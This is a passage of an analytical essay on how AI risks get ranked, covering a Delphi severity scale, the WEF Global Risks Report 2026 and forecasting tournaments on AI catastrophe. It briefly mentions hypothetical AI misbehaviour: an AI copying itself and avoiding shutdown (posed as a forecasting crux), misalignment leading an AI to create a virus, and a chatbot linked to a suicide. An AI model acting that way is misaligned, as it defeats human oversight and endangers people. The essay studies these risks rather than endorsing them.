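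A loss of $50 billion has no level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and catastrophe begins at $100 billion. In an earlier version, catastrophe began at $10 billion. Six experts who tried out the survey while thinking aloud considered this too low, since some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers raised the threshold but didn't raise the top of "severe" to match. The property column has the same gap.

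One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss that fell between two levels. Saeri and colleagues explain that a sixth level would have made the task harder without making the answers much more precise. But they could have closed the gap without adding a level by extending "severe" to $100 billion. The scale would then also have equated one death with $100,000 on both sides of the boundary between the two levels.

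### Lost jobs in a flourishing economy

The scale has no column for unemployment, so experts had to express lost jobs mainly as lost money. One panellist called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. A million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion in a year out of work. The scale counts that as catastrophic harm, though the panellist thought such job losses were entirely possible in a future where society flourishes. At that rate, the scale treats one engineer's annual salary as equal to one human life. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $10 million, which the scale puts on the same level as dozens of casualties.

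Measuring job loss in dollars also gives more weight to people with high salaries. A million call-centre workers on $20,000 would together lose $20 billion in a year, which falls in the gap below "catastrophic". Five million of them would have to lose their jobs to match the engineers' losses, although a person on $20,000 probably has less in savings and may suffer more from losing a job.

All this makes the panel's figure for inequality and unemployment hard to interpret. On average, the experts gave the risk an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Some may have feared mass destitution, while others may have expected only a few well-paid trades to shrink. A government would respond very differently to each, and it can't tell from the average which outcome the experts had in mind.

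The engineers' $100 billion is a gross loss, so it ignores what other people gain. Their former employers save the salaries, and customers may get cheaper software. A panellist who rated AI systems that work less well for some groups had the same difficulty, because poor decisions by such systems would cost some companies money and benefit others. The panellist asked whether to treat that as "a wash".

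Subtracting the gains, as benefit-cost analysis does, would hide the losses of particular people. A policy passes that test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never compensate them. The EPA notes that this leaves out how benefits and costs fall on different people. If every lost salary is somebody else's saving, unemployment almost disappears from a net ranking while the engineers are still out of work. This is a good reason to rank harms by gross losses, although a high score then no longer means that society as a whole is worse off.

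Experts also had to decide what would have happened without AI, the same problem that the kidney formula raised. Hoffmann and Frase count something as an AI harm only if it would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 counts, because the car's software was slow to recognise the pedestrian. Their rule excludes a driverless metro train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance.

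The rule works well when investigators can reconstruct a single accident. It is much harder to apply to a forecast of job losses, because some of the engineers might have lost their jobs in a recession anyway. The Delphi study used categories from Hoffmann and Frase's framework but did not state this rule in its question.

### One event, or five years of losses

A given level of harm over five years could be a single event of that size or many smaller losses that add up to it. Comments on fraud, cyberattacks, false information and discrimination all use $20 billion a year, which is the $100 billion threshold divided by five. One commenter says that AI-assisted scams already exceed that annual amount.

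Anyone who accepts both that estimate and the cumulative reading should put nearly all 100 points for fraud on "catastrophic". An expert who thought of single events would put almost none there, since even a very large scam rarely costs more than a few billion dollars. The panel's average for "catastrophic" was no higher than 21.5 per cent for any risk, so most experts must have rejected either the estimate or the cumulative reading, but we can't tell which from the averages.

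On the cumulative reading, which adds up losses worldwide over five years, almost every risk starts at "substantial", so the two lowest levels are nearly useless. "Negligible" financial harm means less than $10,000, and one panellist pointed out that a single court case in which lawyers rely on citations invented by AI could cost that much. Another gave no points to "minor" harm from competitive dynamics, because "minor" allows no deaths and a teenager had already died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Some panellists still expected mitigations to move harm from AI failures or toxic content towards "minor", which suggests they had smaller events in mind.

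The difference matters most for slow harms such as unemployment. Mylius's tool scored one incident at a time, and people seldom report a lost job as an incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a later version of the scale, states that it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to apply the scale to a five-year period, but they acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching a threshold than a gradual social change doing so.

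### Harms without a column

The ten columns also leave out psychological harm, such as distress, dependence or loneliness, although Saeri and colleagues write that they wanted a scale for physical, financial, psychological and societal harm. Hoffmann and Frase had named psychological harm as a category that users of their framework could add, and MIT has since added it to the tracker.

Experts could still count psychological harm through its consequences, with odd results. In the earlier example of two million chatbot users with mild but lasting anxiety, nobody has a physical injury, so the harm is negligible on the first column. If each of them spends $1,000 on therapy, the total is $2 billion and the harm becomes severe, three levels higher. The rating rises because people can afford treatment, even though treatment presumably leaves them better off. One panellist considered deaths when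 rating the loss of human agency, and gave severe harm a 10 per cent chance partly because people's daily use of AI for emotional support might lead to more suicides.

An extra column would need anchors, which are hard to write for harm that outsiders cannot observe. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might say the fans were disappointed and others that they suffered emotional distress, but only distress would count as harm. Spot checks of Mylius's tool found a similar difficulty. The tool's severity scores may have differed from a human's by one or two levels in about a fifth of incidents, and disagreements were more common in categories that depend on description than in those with numbers.

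The missing column may explain why overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), followed by power centralisation (23.5), large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). Competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five by severity, were not in the top five by concern.

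Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that people may choose risks outside their expertise because those risks are prominent. Everyone could vote on overreliance, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. The second is that experts may care about something the severity scale does not fully capture, which fits the fact that the scale has no column for psychological harm.

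The data could help separate these explanations. If the 111 specialists chose overreliance as a top concern at least as often as everyone else did, its prominence among non-specialists cannot explain the gap. The question itself still might, because someone can reasonably worry most about a harm that is almost certain but moderate, and such a harm will never score highly for severity.

The scale also had no column for the welfare of AI systems, so the researchers told experts to use the human and civil rights column and adjust it where appropriate. Experts disagreed about which harm they were rating. One thought current systems very probably had no welfare to damage, and worried that people would make bad decisions because they believed otherwise. Another was more than 99.999 per cent sure that there was no risk, but added that otherwise the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse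 than all factory farming. The scale's top level begins at a million human deaths, so a rating cannot show how far above that threshold such a harm would be.

The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. They kept overreliance in the ranking without a similar warning. Overreliance was easier to rate because some of its harms are concrete: unsafe use of AI in a medical emergency can cause injury, and bad advice can cost money. But to the extent that its harm is psychological, its 20th place deserves the same caution.

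### Averaging the levels

In the mean severity score, the step from negligible to minor harm counts as much as the step from severe to catastrophic. Two invented risks show how much this equal spacing affects the results. In the last column, each level is instead ten times worse than the one below.

| Share of points | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean (1 to 5) | Mean (1 to 10,000) |
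|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 10% | 40% | 45% | 5% | 3.45 | 991 |
| Risk B | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 3.10 | 2,717 |

Risk A is almost certain to do moderate or severe damage but rarely ends in catastrophe. Risk B often does little damage but has a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. A ranks clearly higher if the severity levels are evenly spaced, but B is nearly three times as bad as A if each level is ten times as severe as the one below it.

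B overtakes A once each level is about 1.6 times as bad as the one below, well short of tenfold. The scale's own thresholds rise much faster than that. In the financial column, they rise a hundredfold from "minor" ($10,000) to "substantial" ($1 million), another hundredfold to "severe" ($100 million) and a thousandfold to "catastrophic" ($100 billion). The threshold for deaths rises from one to 100 and then to a million.

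One can defend the 1-to-5 average as a rough indication of the order of magnitude of a typical harm, like an average of earthquake magnitudes. It does not give expected harm, because a catastrophe thousands of times worse than a substantial harm scores only two points higher.

The coding probably affects at least one comparison in the real ranking, between false information (fifth by mean severity, with 12.8 per cent on catastrophe) and AI misalignment (outside the top five, with about 17 per cent). With tenfold steps, the catastrophic share alone adds 1,280 to the score for false information and about 1,700 to the score for misalignment. Given the published mean for false information, its lower levels can add only about 250 to 640, for a total of roughly 1,530 to 1,920. Misalignment has about 1,700 before its lower levels are counted, so it would probably score higher. With hundredfold steps,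 which are closer to those in the financial column, it would score higher however the experts spread their remaining points.

This does not yet show that misalignment is the worse risk, because different experts rated the two risks and the gap could be due to chance. The catastrophes may also differ in size. The panellist who put the annual threshold at $20 billion argued that the damage from false information already exceeds it. A comment on misalignment describes an AI system that creates a virus and wipes out humanity. Both outcomes fall in the top level, so they receive the same number, whether that is 5 or 10,000.

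### The case for a single scale

Saeri and colleagues argue that they needed a common scale to compare risks to lives, money, rights and democracy, so they adapted the best one they could find. They do not claim that its anchors are equivalent. They thought five levels with concrete examples were enough to keep experts consistent without overloading them, and they consider some imprecision unavoidable when one scale has to cover 24 risks.

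The alternatives also had drawbacks. If each expert had decided privately what "severe" meant, they would have weighed harms against each other differently, and nobody could have checked how. Leaving out the intangible harms would have given democracy and privacy no weight. Because the researchers published the whole scale, readers can at least work out that it equates a death with $100,000 and object to that.

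The researchers propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. It could easily correct slips such as the gap below $100 billion. Agreeing on how many deaths equal the end of democracy would be a different kind of task, because that is a question of value. But the experts could still state openly how much of one harm they treat as equal to another, as some health researchers do.

Correcting the ranking with better anchors would require a new panel, because the 2026 panellists reported only levels. Someone who gave a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe with $100 billion in mind might give 1 per cent if the threshold were $14 trillion, and nobody can calculate the second figure from the first. An extra question about which of the ten kinds of harm each expert had in mind would show how much of a risk's score came from deaths and how much from money.

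## One survey, three ranks for AI: the Global Risks Report 2026

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks the harms of AI eighth, 30th and fifth among the same 33 global risks. All three ranks come from one survey, which ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025. They differ because respondents answered two questions and looked ahead over three periods.

The organisers received 1,564 responses from their network and used 1,302, after removing duplicates, empty forms and any completed in less than two minutes. About 38 per cent of respondents worked in business, 24 per cent in academia and 10 per cent in government. They came from many fields, and probably few specialise in AI. Unlike the Delphi panellists, they could all rate every risk.

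### Two questions and three periods

| Period | Task | Answer | Scoring | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Choose the risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026" | One of the 33 risks | Number of people who chose it | 8th (4 per cent) |
| Two years | "Estimate the likely impact (severity) of the following risks" | 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity) | Simple average | 30th (3.50) |
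| Ten years | The same | The same | The same | 5th (5.28) |

All 1,302 people chose a risk for 2026, and 1,105 scored at least one risk over at least one of the longer periods.

Only the two ends of the severity scale have labels, so respondents had no example of a 3 or a 6. The World Economic Forum meant severity to cover effects on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide, but left each respondent to decide how many deaths are as bad as a recession. Two respondents who expect the same future could therefore give different scores if one reserves 7 for human extinction and the other would give it to a deep recession.

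"Likely impact" is also ambiguous. It could mean the damage if the event happens, or the damage after allowing for the chance that it won't. Respondents probably allowed for that chance at least partly, because they put natural disasters unrelated to weather last in the ten-year ranking. That category includes volcanoes and asteroid strikes, and a large asteroid could do more damage than anything else on the list. The ambiguity matters most for unlikely catastrophes. Two people who both see a 2 per cent chance that AI kills a billion people could reasonably score it 7 and 2, if only the second allows for how unlikely it is.

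### Counting first choices and averaging scores

AI ranks 22 places lower on the two-year list than on the 2026 list. The change of question can explain much more of this drop than the longer period, which probably explains little because the two years include 2026.

About 52 of the 1,302 respondents (4%) chose AI, which was enough to rank it eighth. The other 1,250 could all have thought AI harmless without lowering its rank, whereas an average would have included their low scores.

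Suppose that 100 people score five risks from 1 to 7, and each also names the risk they scored highest.

| Group | AI | Trade war | Floods | Inflation | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 people | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 people | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 people | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Times named | 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Average score | 2.80 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.20 | 5.00 |

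AI ranks first by number of votes and last by average score, though both rankings come from the same opinions. Everyone considers pollution fairly serious but nobody picks it as their top concern, so it gets no votes but has an average score close to the highest.

Some risks in the real survey follow the same pattern as pollution in the table. Fewer than 1 per cent of respondents named online harms, such as harassment and cyberbullying, as the most likely crisis of 2026. Online harms therefore ranked 32nd by count, but they ranked 12th by average severity over two years. Pollution ranked 24th by count in the survey and ninth by average severity.

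It is less certain that a worried minority explains AI's two ranks. The 2026 question is about how likely a crisis is, and the other is about how much damage to expect, so a respondent might think an AI crisis likely but expect the damage to be modest. The organisers could check the two-year scores that those 52 or so people gave AI. If most were 6 or 7, the minority explanation would look right.

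In a second survey, between March and June 2025, the World Economic Forum asked over 11,000 business executives in 116 economies to pick the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI was among the five most frequent choices in 20 countries and came first in three. This somewhat supports the idea that AI ranks higher when organisers count people's main worries than when they average scores, even with the period fixed at two years. But the executives were a different group from the first survey's respondents, and they were considering their own countries rather than the world.

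Neither list can support fine distinctions. In the count for 2026, one percentage point is 13 people. Economic downturn has 5 per cent, AI 4 and inequality 3, so a few dozen people answering differently could have put AI anywhere from sixth to tenth. The averages are also close together. Over ten years, AI ranks fifth with 5.28 and geoeconomic confrontation (tariffs, sanctions and other economic weapons) ranks 19th with 4.57. That is a difference of 0.71 points over 14 places, or about 0.05 points a place.

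### Two years and ten years

The rise from 30th to fifth is easier to interpret because the question, the scale and the scoring stay the same. AI's average score rises by 1.78 points, and it climbs more places than any other risk. Two environmental risks climb almost as far: biodiversity loss goes from 26th to second, with the largest increase in score on the list, and critical change to the Earth's systems, such as collapsing ice sheets, goes from 24th to third. Geoeconomic confrontation drops from first to 19th.

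That drop suggests how respondents read the question. "Over a 10-year period" could mean all the damage between now and 2035, or how bad things will be towards the end of that period. On the first reading, no risk should score lower over ten years than over two, because the ten years include the first two, but geoeconomic confrontation did. Some respondents must therefore have been thinking of conditions in the 2030s, or have scored the risks relative to each other and marked geoeconomic confrontation down because climate risks looked so much worse. Either is possible because the scale has no anchors.

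A government would put AI near the bottom of its list if it planned two years ahead and near the top if it planned ten years ahead. But the two-year list is a poor guide to what can wait. If it takes eight years to train inspectors, agree on rules and build up research, preventing a harm that arrives in year ten requires money in year two. To use the two lists together, the government would also need to know how long prevention takes, which respondents did not estimate.

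### Where AI ends and other risks begin

The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons for AI's 30th place. Respondents may see its dangers as still distant, or they may see them as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The first reason also fits AI's rise to fifth in the later period. The second does not explain the rise by itself, because the list included the same competing risks for both periods, but it may have lowered AI's score in both.

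The entry for AI covers any negative consequence of advances in AI for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so it overlaps a lot with other entries on the list. For example, psychological damage, lost jobs and mass death caused by AI could each also go under another entry.

| Harm | Other entries that could cover it | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological damage | Online harms | 12th | 18th |
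| | Decline in health and well-being | 31st | 28th |
| Lost jobs | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13th | 14th |
| | Inequality | 7th | 7th |
| Mass death | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| | Infectious diseases | 27th | 22nd |

The survey lists misinformation (ranked second over two years and fourth over ten) and cyber insecurity (sixth and eighth) separately from AI. Its definition of infectious diseases includes the release of man-made pathogens, and its definition of unemployment includes displacement due to automation. Two people with the same fear of automation could therefore give a high score to AI, to unemployment or to both.

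The survey also showed each respondent ten risks drawn at random and asked them to choose, for each one, up to five others it would be likely to trigger. The World Economic Forum mapped the answers, including only links that at least a quarter of respondents identified. The part of the map around AI includes unemployment, inequality, misinformation, cyber insecurity and online harms. Armed conflict does not appear there, which fits poorly with the suggestion that respondents had counted AI risks under armed conflict. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are missing too, although AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks were the Delphi panel's most common top concern.

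Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, argue that drawing up categories requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking. Some of their criteria for a good list appear in the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011). The categories should leave out nothing relevant, not overlap, and be similar enough for people to judge them all by the same attributes. The 33 global risks overlap and are hard to judge by the same attributes, since AI is a cause, war is an event and inequality is a lasting condition.

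Suppose organisers ask 100 people to compare floods with three separate AI risks: job losses, fraud and weapons. Forty people name floods as their top risk, score them 6 and give each AI risk a 3. The other 60 form three groups of 20. Each group names a different AI risk as its top risk, scores it 7, and gives the other two AI risks a 3 and floods a 4. The organisers then merge the three AI risks into one and ask the same people again.

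| List | Entry | Times named | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as three entries | Floods | 40 | 4.8 |
| | AI job losses | 20 | 3.8 |
| | AI fraud | 20 | 3.8 |
| | AI weapons | 20 | 3.8 |
| AI as one entry | AI | 60 | 5.4 or 3.8 |
| | Floods | 40 | 4.8 |

Merging the AI categories moves AI to first place by count, because votes for AI are no longer split between them. The effect on the average score depends on how respondents rate a mixed category. If they rate it by its worst part, AI gets 5.4 and overtakes floods, but if they average the parts, it stays at 3.8. The Delphi panel had a rule for this, but in this survey's severity question, respondents choose for themselves.

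The published shares allow a rough version of this exercise with real answers. For 2026, 7 per cent of respondents named misinformation, 3 per cent cyber insecurity, 3 per cent inequality and 2 per cent unemployment. If a third of those people were mainly worried about AI's contribution and had named AI instead, its share would have been about 9 per cent, putting it third, ahead of extreme weather. The fraction is a guess, but it doesn't have to be large to move AI up several places.

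The list splits environmental risk into six entries, which can make it look less important in one ranking and more important in another. Together the six drew about 15 per cent of the choices for 2026, roughly the same share as armed conflict, which ranked second, but extreme weather was the only one of them to make the top ten. The ten-year ranking uses average scores, so entries don't take votes from each other, and environmental risks fill five of its top ten places. A reader who counts places would conclude that environmental risks dominate the next decade, partly because the list divides them into six entries.

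American states and agencies had the same problem when they ranked environmental hazards. Vermont ranked outdoor air pollution as one hazard, while Arizona divided it into three, including fine particles and hazardous pollutants (Konisky, *Comparative Risk Projects*, 1999). Konisky considers either approach legitimate as long as the people doing the ranking understand the definitions, but the difference makes the states' results hard to compare.

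Morgan and colleagues think it could be useful to repeat a ranking with different categories, though they doubt that agencies have the money or patience. An online survey could do this cheaply by giving a random half of the respondents the current list and the other half a list that divides AI into jobs, weapons, misinformation and so on. Readers could then be more confident in a risk's rank if it was the same on both lists.

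### What the survey is good for

The World Economic Forum's report describes a range of possible futures, with the aim of preventing or managing the bad ones. Its preface states that it "does not offer predictions". The report uses three periods to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities.

The survey works best as a record of what influential people worry about and how their worries change. The organisers keep the concepts on the list broadly the same from year to year, so a reader can compare each year's answers to the same question about the same time horizon. Since the previous survey, AI has moved into the top ten for the year ahead and risen from sixth to fifth in the ten-year ranking, though a rise of one place could easily be noise. A government can't use the scores to work out how many people AI might harm or how much to spend on preventing it, because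 a score of 5.28 has no fixed meaning in deaths, money or probability.

The 2026 edition, published in January, was still the latest in December 2026, and the next should follow in early 2027. Other organisations have published newer surveys. The United Nations questioned 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks and found that concern about AI and other frontier technologies had risen sharply, although inaction on climate change remained the most important risk. The *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), which Ipsos produced with the insurer AXA, found that AI had overtaken climate change as experts' top concern. Neither survey continues the World Economic Forum's series, so if AI ranks fifth in one survey and first in another, that does not mean it has risen four places.

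## Combining experts who disagree about catastrophe: forecasting tournaments and risk models

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of events defined precisely enough to check later whether they happened. These estimates are less vague than the World Economic Forum's severity scores, but well-informed people can still disagree widely. In the largest tournament on threats to humanity, the AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times that of the superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions. Ranking harms requires combining a panel's estimates into one number, and the method used can determine whether a catastrophe ranks first or last.

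### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged reasons in teams and revised their forecasts. They could earn bonuses for writing persuasive reasons.

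The organisers could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer and earn more for predicting well. In both groups, people who predicted others' answers more accurately gave lower estimates of risk. This would be a reason to favour the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting their colleagues are also better at predicting the distant future, but nobody knows yet whether they are. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting answers only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other.

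The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The table gives each group's median forecast for AI.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
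| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Even within one group, AI's rank depended on how the event was defined. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, at 4 per cent, higher than for an AI catastrophe. But they thought extinction, meaning the death of nearly everyone, was about five times as likely to come from AI as from nuclear war, which they put at 0.074 per cent.

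The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. According to a comment on the announcement, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The background reading listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5 per cent, which may have drawn some answers towards that figure.

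Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. An employee of the institute expected the wording to sway the tournament's participants less, since experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the two medians differed almost a millionfold, so even a much weaker effect could matter.

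### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither group materially changed the other's mind. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for views they already held, with little risk of embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI did make especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

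In their own explanations, participants criticized how the discussions were run. Some waited more than a week for a reply in the written discussions, and one had forgotten the details by the time feedback arrived. Others wanted calls instead of comment threads, or smaller teams.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 addressed several of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the two groups who took part: 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

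The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited outside events, namely the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

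Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The two groups also don't seem to differ much about anything observable by 2030. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

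Stubbornness on this scale may be unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent that they had not, and 41 per cent that it was complicated. But those projects could often test the two theories with an experiment, which is impossible for forecasts about the year 2100.

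People new to the subject change their minds more easily. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares and a discussion of it. Soares argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. When a panel converges, its organiser should therefore check whether its members had views to begin with.

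### Who has been right so far

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four AI questions. The first three questions are about tests for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
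|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four outcomes was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65.

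Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. People's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so keeping only those who did best on the resolved questions would hardly change the panel's estimate of extinction risk.

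A superforecaster who underestimated the speed of AI progress has some reason to raise their estimate of the danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same progress, so most of the disagreement must be about what such an AI would do and how people would respond.

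### The newer panel

Since 2025, the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute wants to map the full range of views about AI and find out why people hold them (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*).

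Events seem to have done what the debates did not. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale up to 10, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Superforecasters now expect some milestones slightly sooner than the experts do. Both groups may still be too cautious about speed: they predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 per cent reliability, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey had closed. (LEAP's experts are a different group from the tournament's, so this is only loosely a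 sequel.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It gives the median answer for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and for one where AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
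|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI's place among other threats also changes with the scenario. The median expert attributed about 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. A ranking that doesn't specify the scenario will partly reflect each panellist's guess about how fast AI will progress.

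Superforecasters were more worried than experts about a much smaller disaster. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 per cent for the experts and 35 per cent for the public. Experts gave a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2031, which implies an overall probability of roughly 15 per cent by that date.

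That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2026 Delphi study, whose panel gave "dangerous capabilities" alone a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi threshold was the same $100 billion but required a million deaths instead of 50, so its probability should have been lower. The panels had different members, and some Delphi experts may have added up five years of losses, whereas LEAP's question covered a single event. The Delphi study also reports panel means, while LEAP mostly reports medians.

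### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The mean of a panel's probabilities is their sum divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle estimate. To use the geometric mean of odds, one first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20 per cent becomes 0.25. One then multiplies the odds of all n experts together, takes the nth root, and turns the result, o, back into a probability with o/(1 + o).

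Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 0.1, 1, 2, 10 and 50 per cent. The odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 0.000000023, and its fifth root is 0.0297, which converts to a combined probability of 2.9 per cent. All five experts put a financial crash at 5 per cent and a failure of the power grid at 2.5 per cent. Assume, for simplicity, that the three disasters would be equally bad.

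| Rule | Pandemic | Crash | Grid failure | Place of the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 5% | 2.5% | 1st |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 5% | 2.5% | 2nd |
| Median | 2% | 5% | 2.5% | 3rd |

The pandemic takes every possible place in the ranking depending on the rule for combining the estimates, although the estimates themselves stay the same. This happens because the experts disagree about the pandemic but agree about the other harms. Experts often disagree most about unprecedented harms, so the ranks of tail risks depend most on the rule.

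Real surveys have the same pattern. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Since the lower half of the answers can't average more than 5 per cent, the upper half must average at least 27 per cent. If all these researchers gave some equally bad disaster a 10 per cent chance, the AI catastrophe would rank above it by the mean and below it by the median.

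The mean gives the correct expected harm for someone who thinks that one of the experts is right but has no idea which. Splitting a category also leaves the total unchanged. If the organisers split the pandemic into accidents and attacks that can't both happen, the means for the two parts sum to the mean for the whole. The drawback is that a single expert contributes 10 of the 12.6 points in the example.

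An expert whose estimate is already above the median could raise it from 50 per cent to 99 without changing the median. This protects the result from one extreme estimate, but the median could also stay the same if almost half the panel became certain of disaster.

The geometric mean of odds treats new evidence consistently. Suppose two experts put a risk at 10 and 50 per cent, and both then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the risk is real. They should move to 50 and 90 per cent. Their arithmetic mean rises from 30 to 70 per cent, but applying the same evidence directly to 30 per cent gives 79. The geometric mean of their odds gives 25 per cent before and 75 after, and applying the evidence directly to 25 per cent also gives 75. However, this rule is sensitive to confident sceptics. If the lowest of the five pandemic estimates fell from 0.1 per cent to one in a million, the combined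 figure would fall from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent, and a single estimate of zero would make the combined figure zero.

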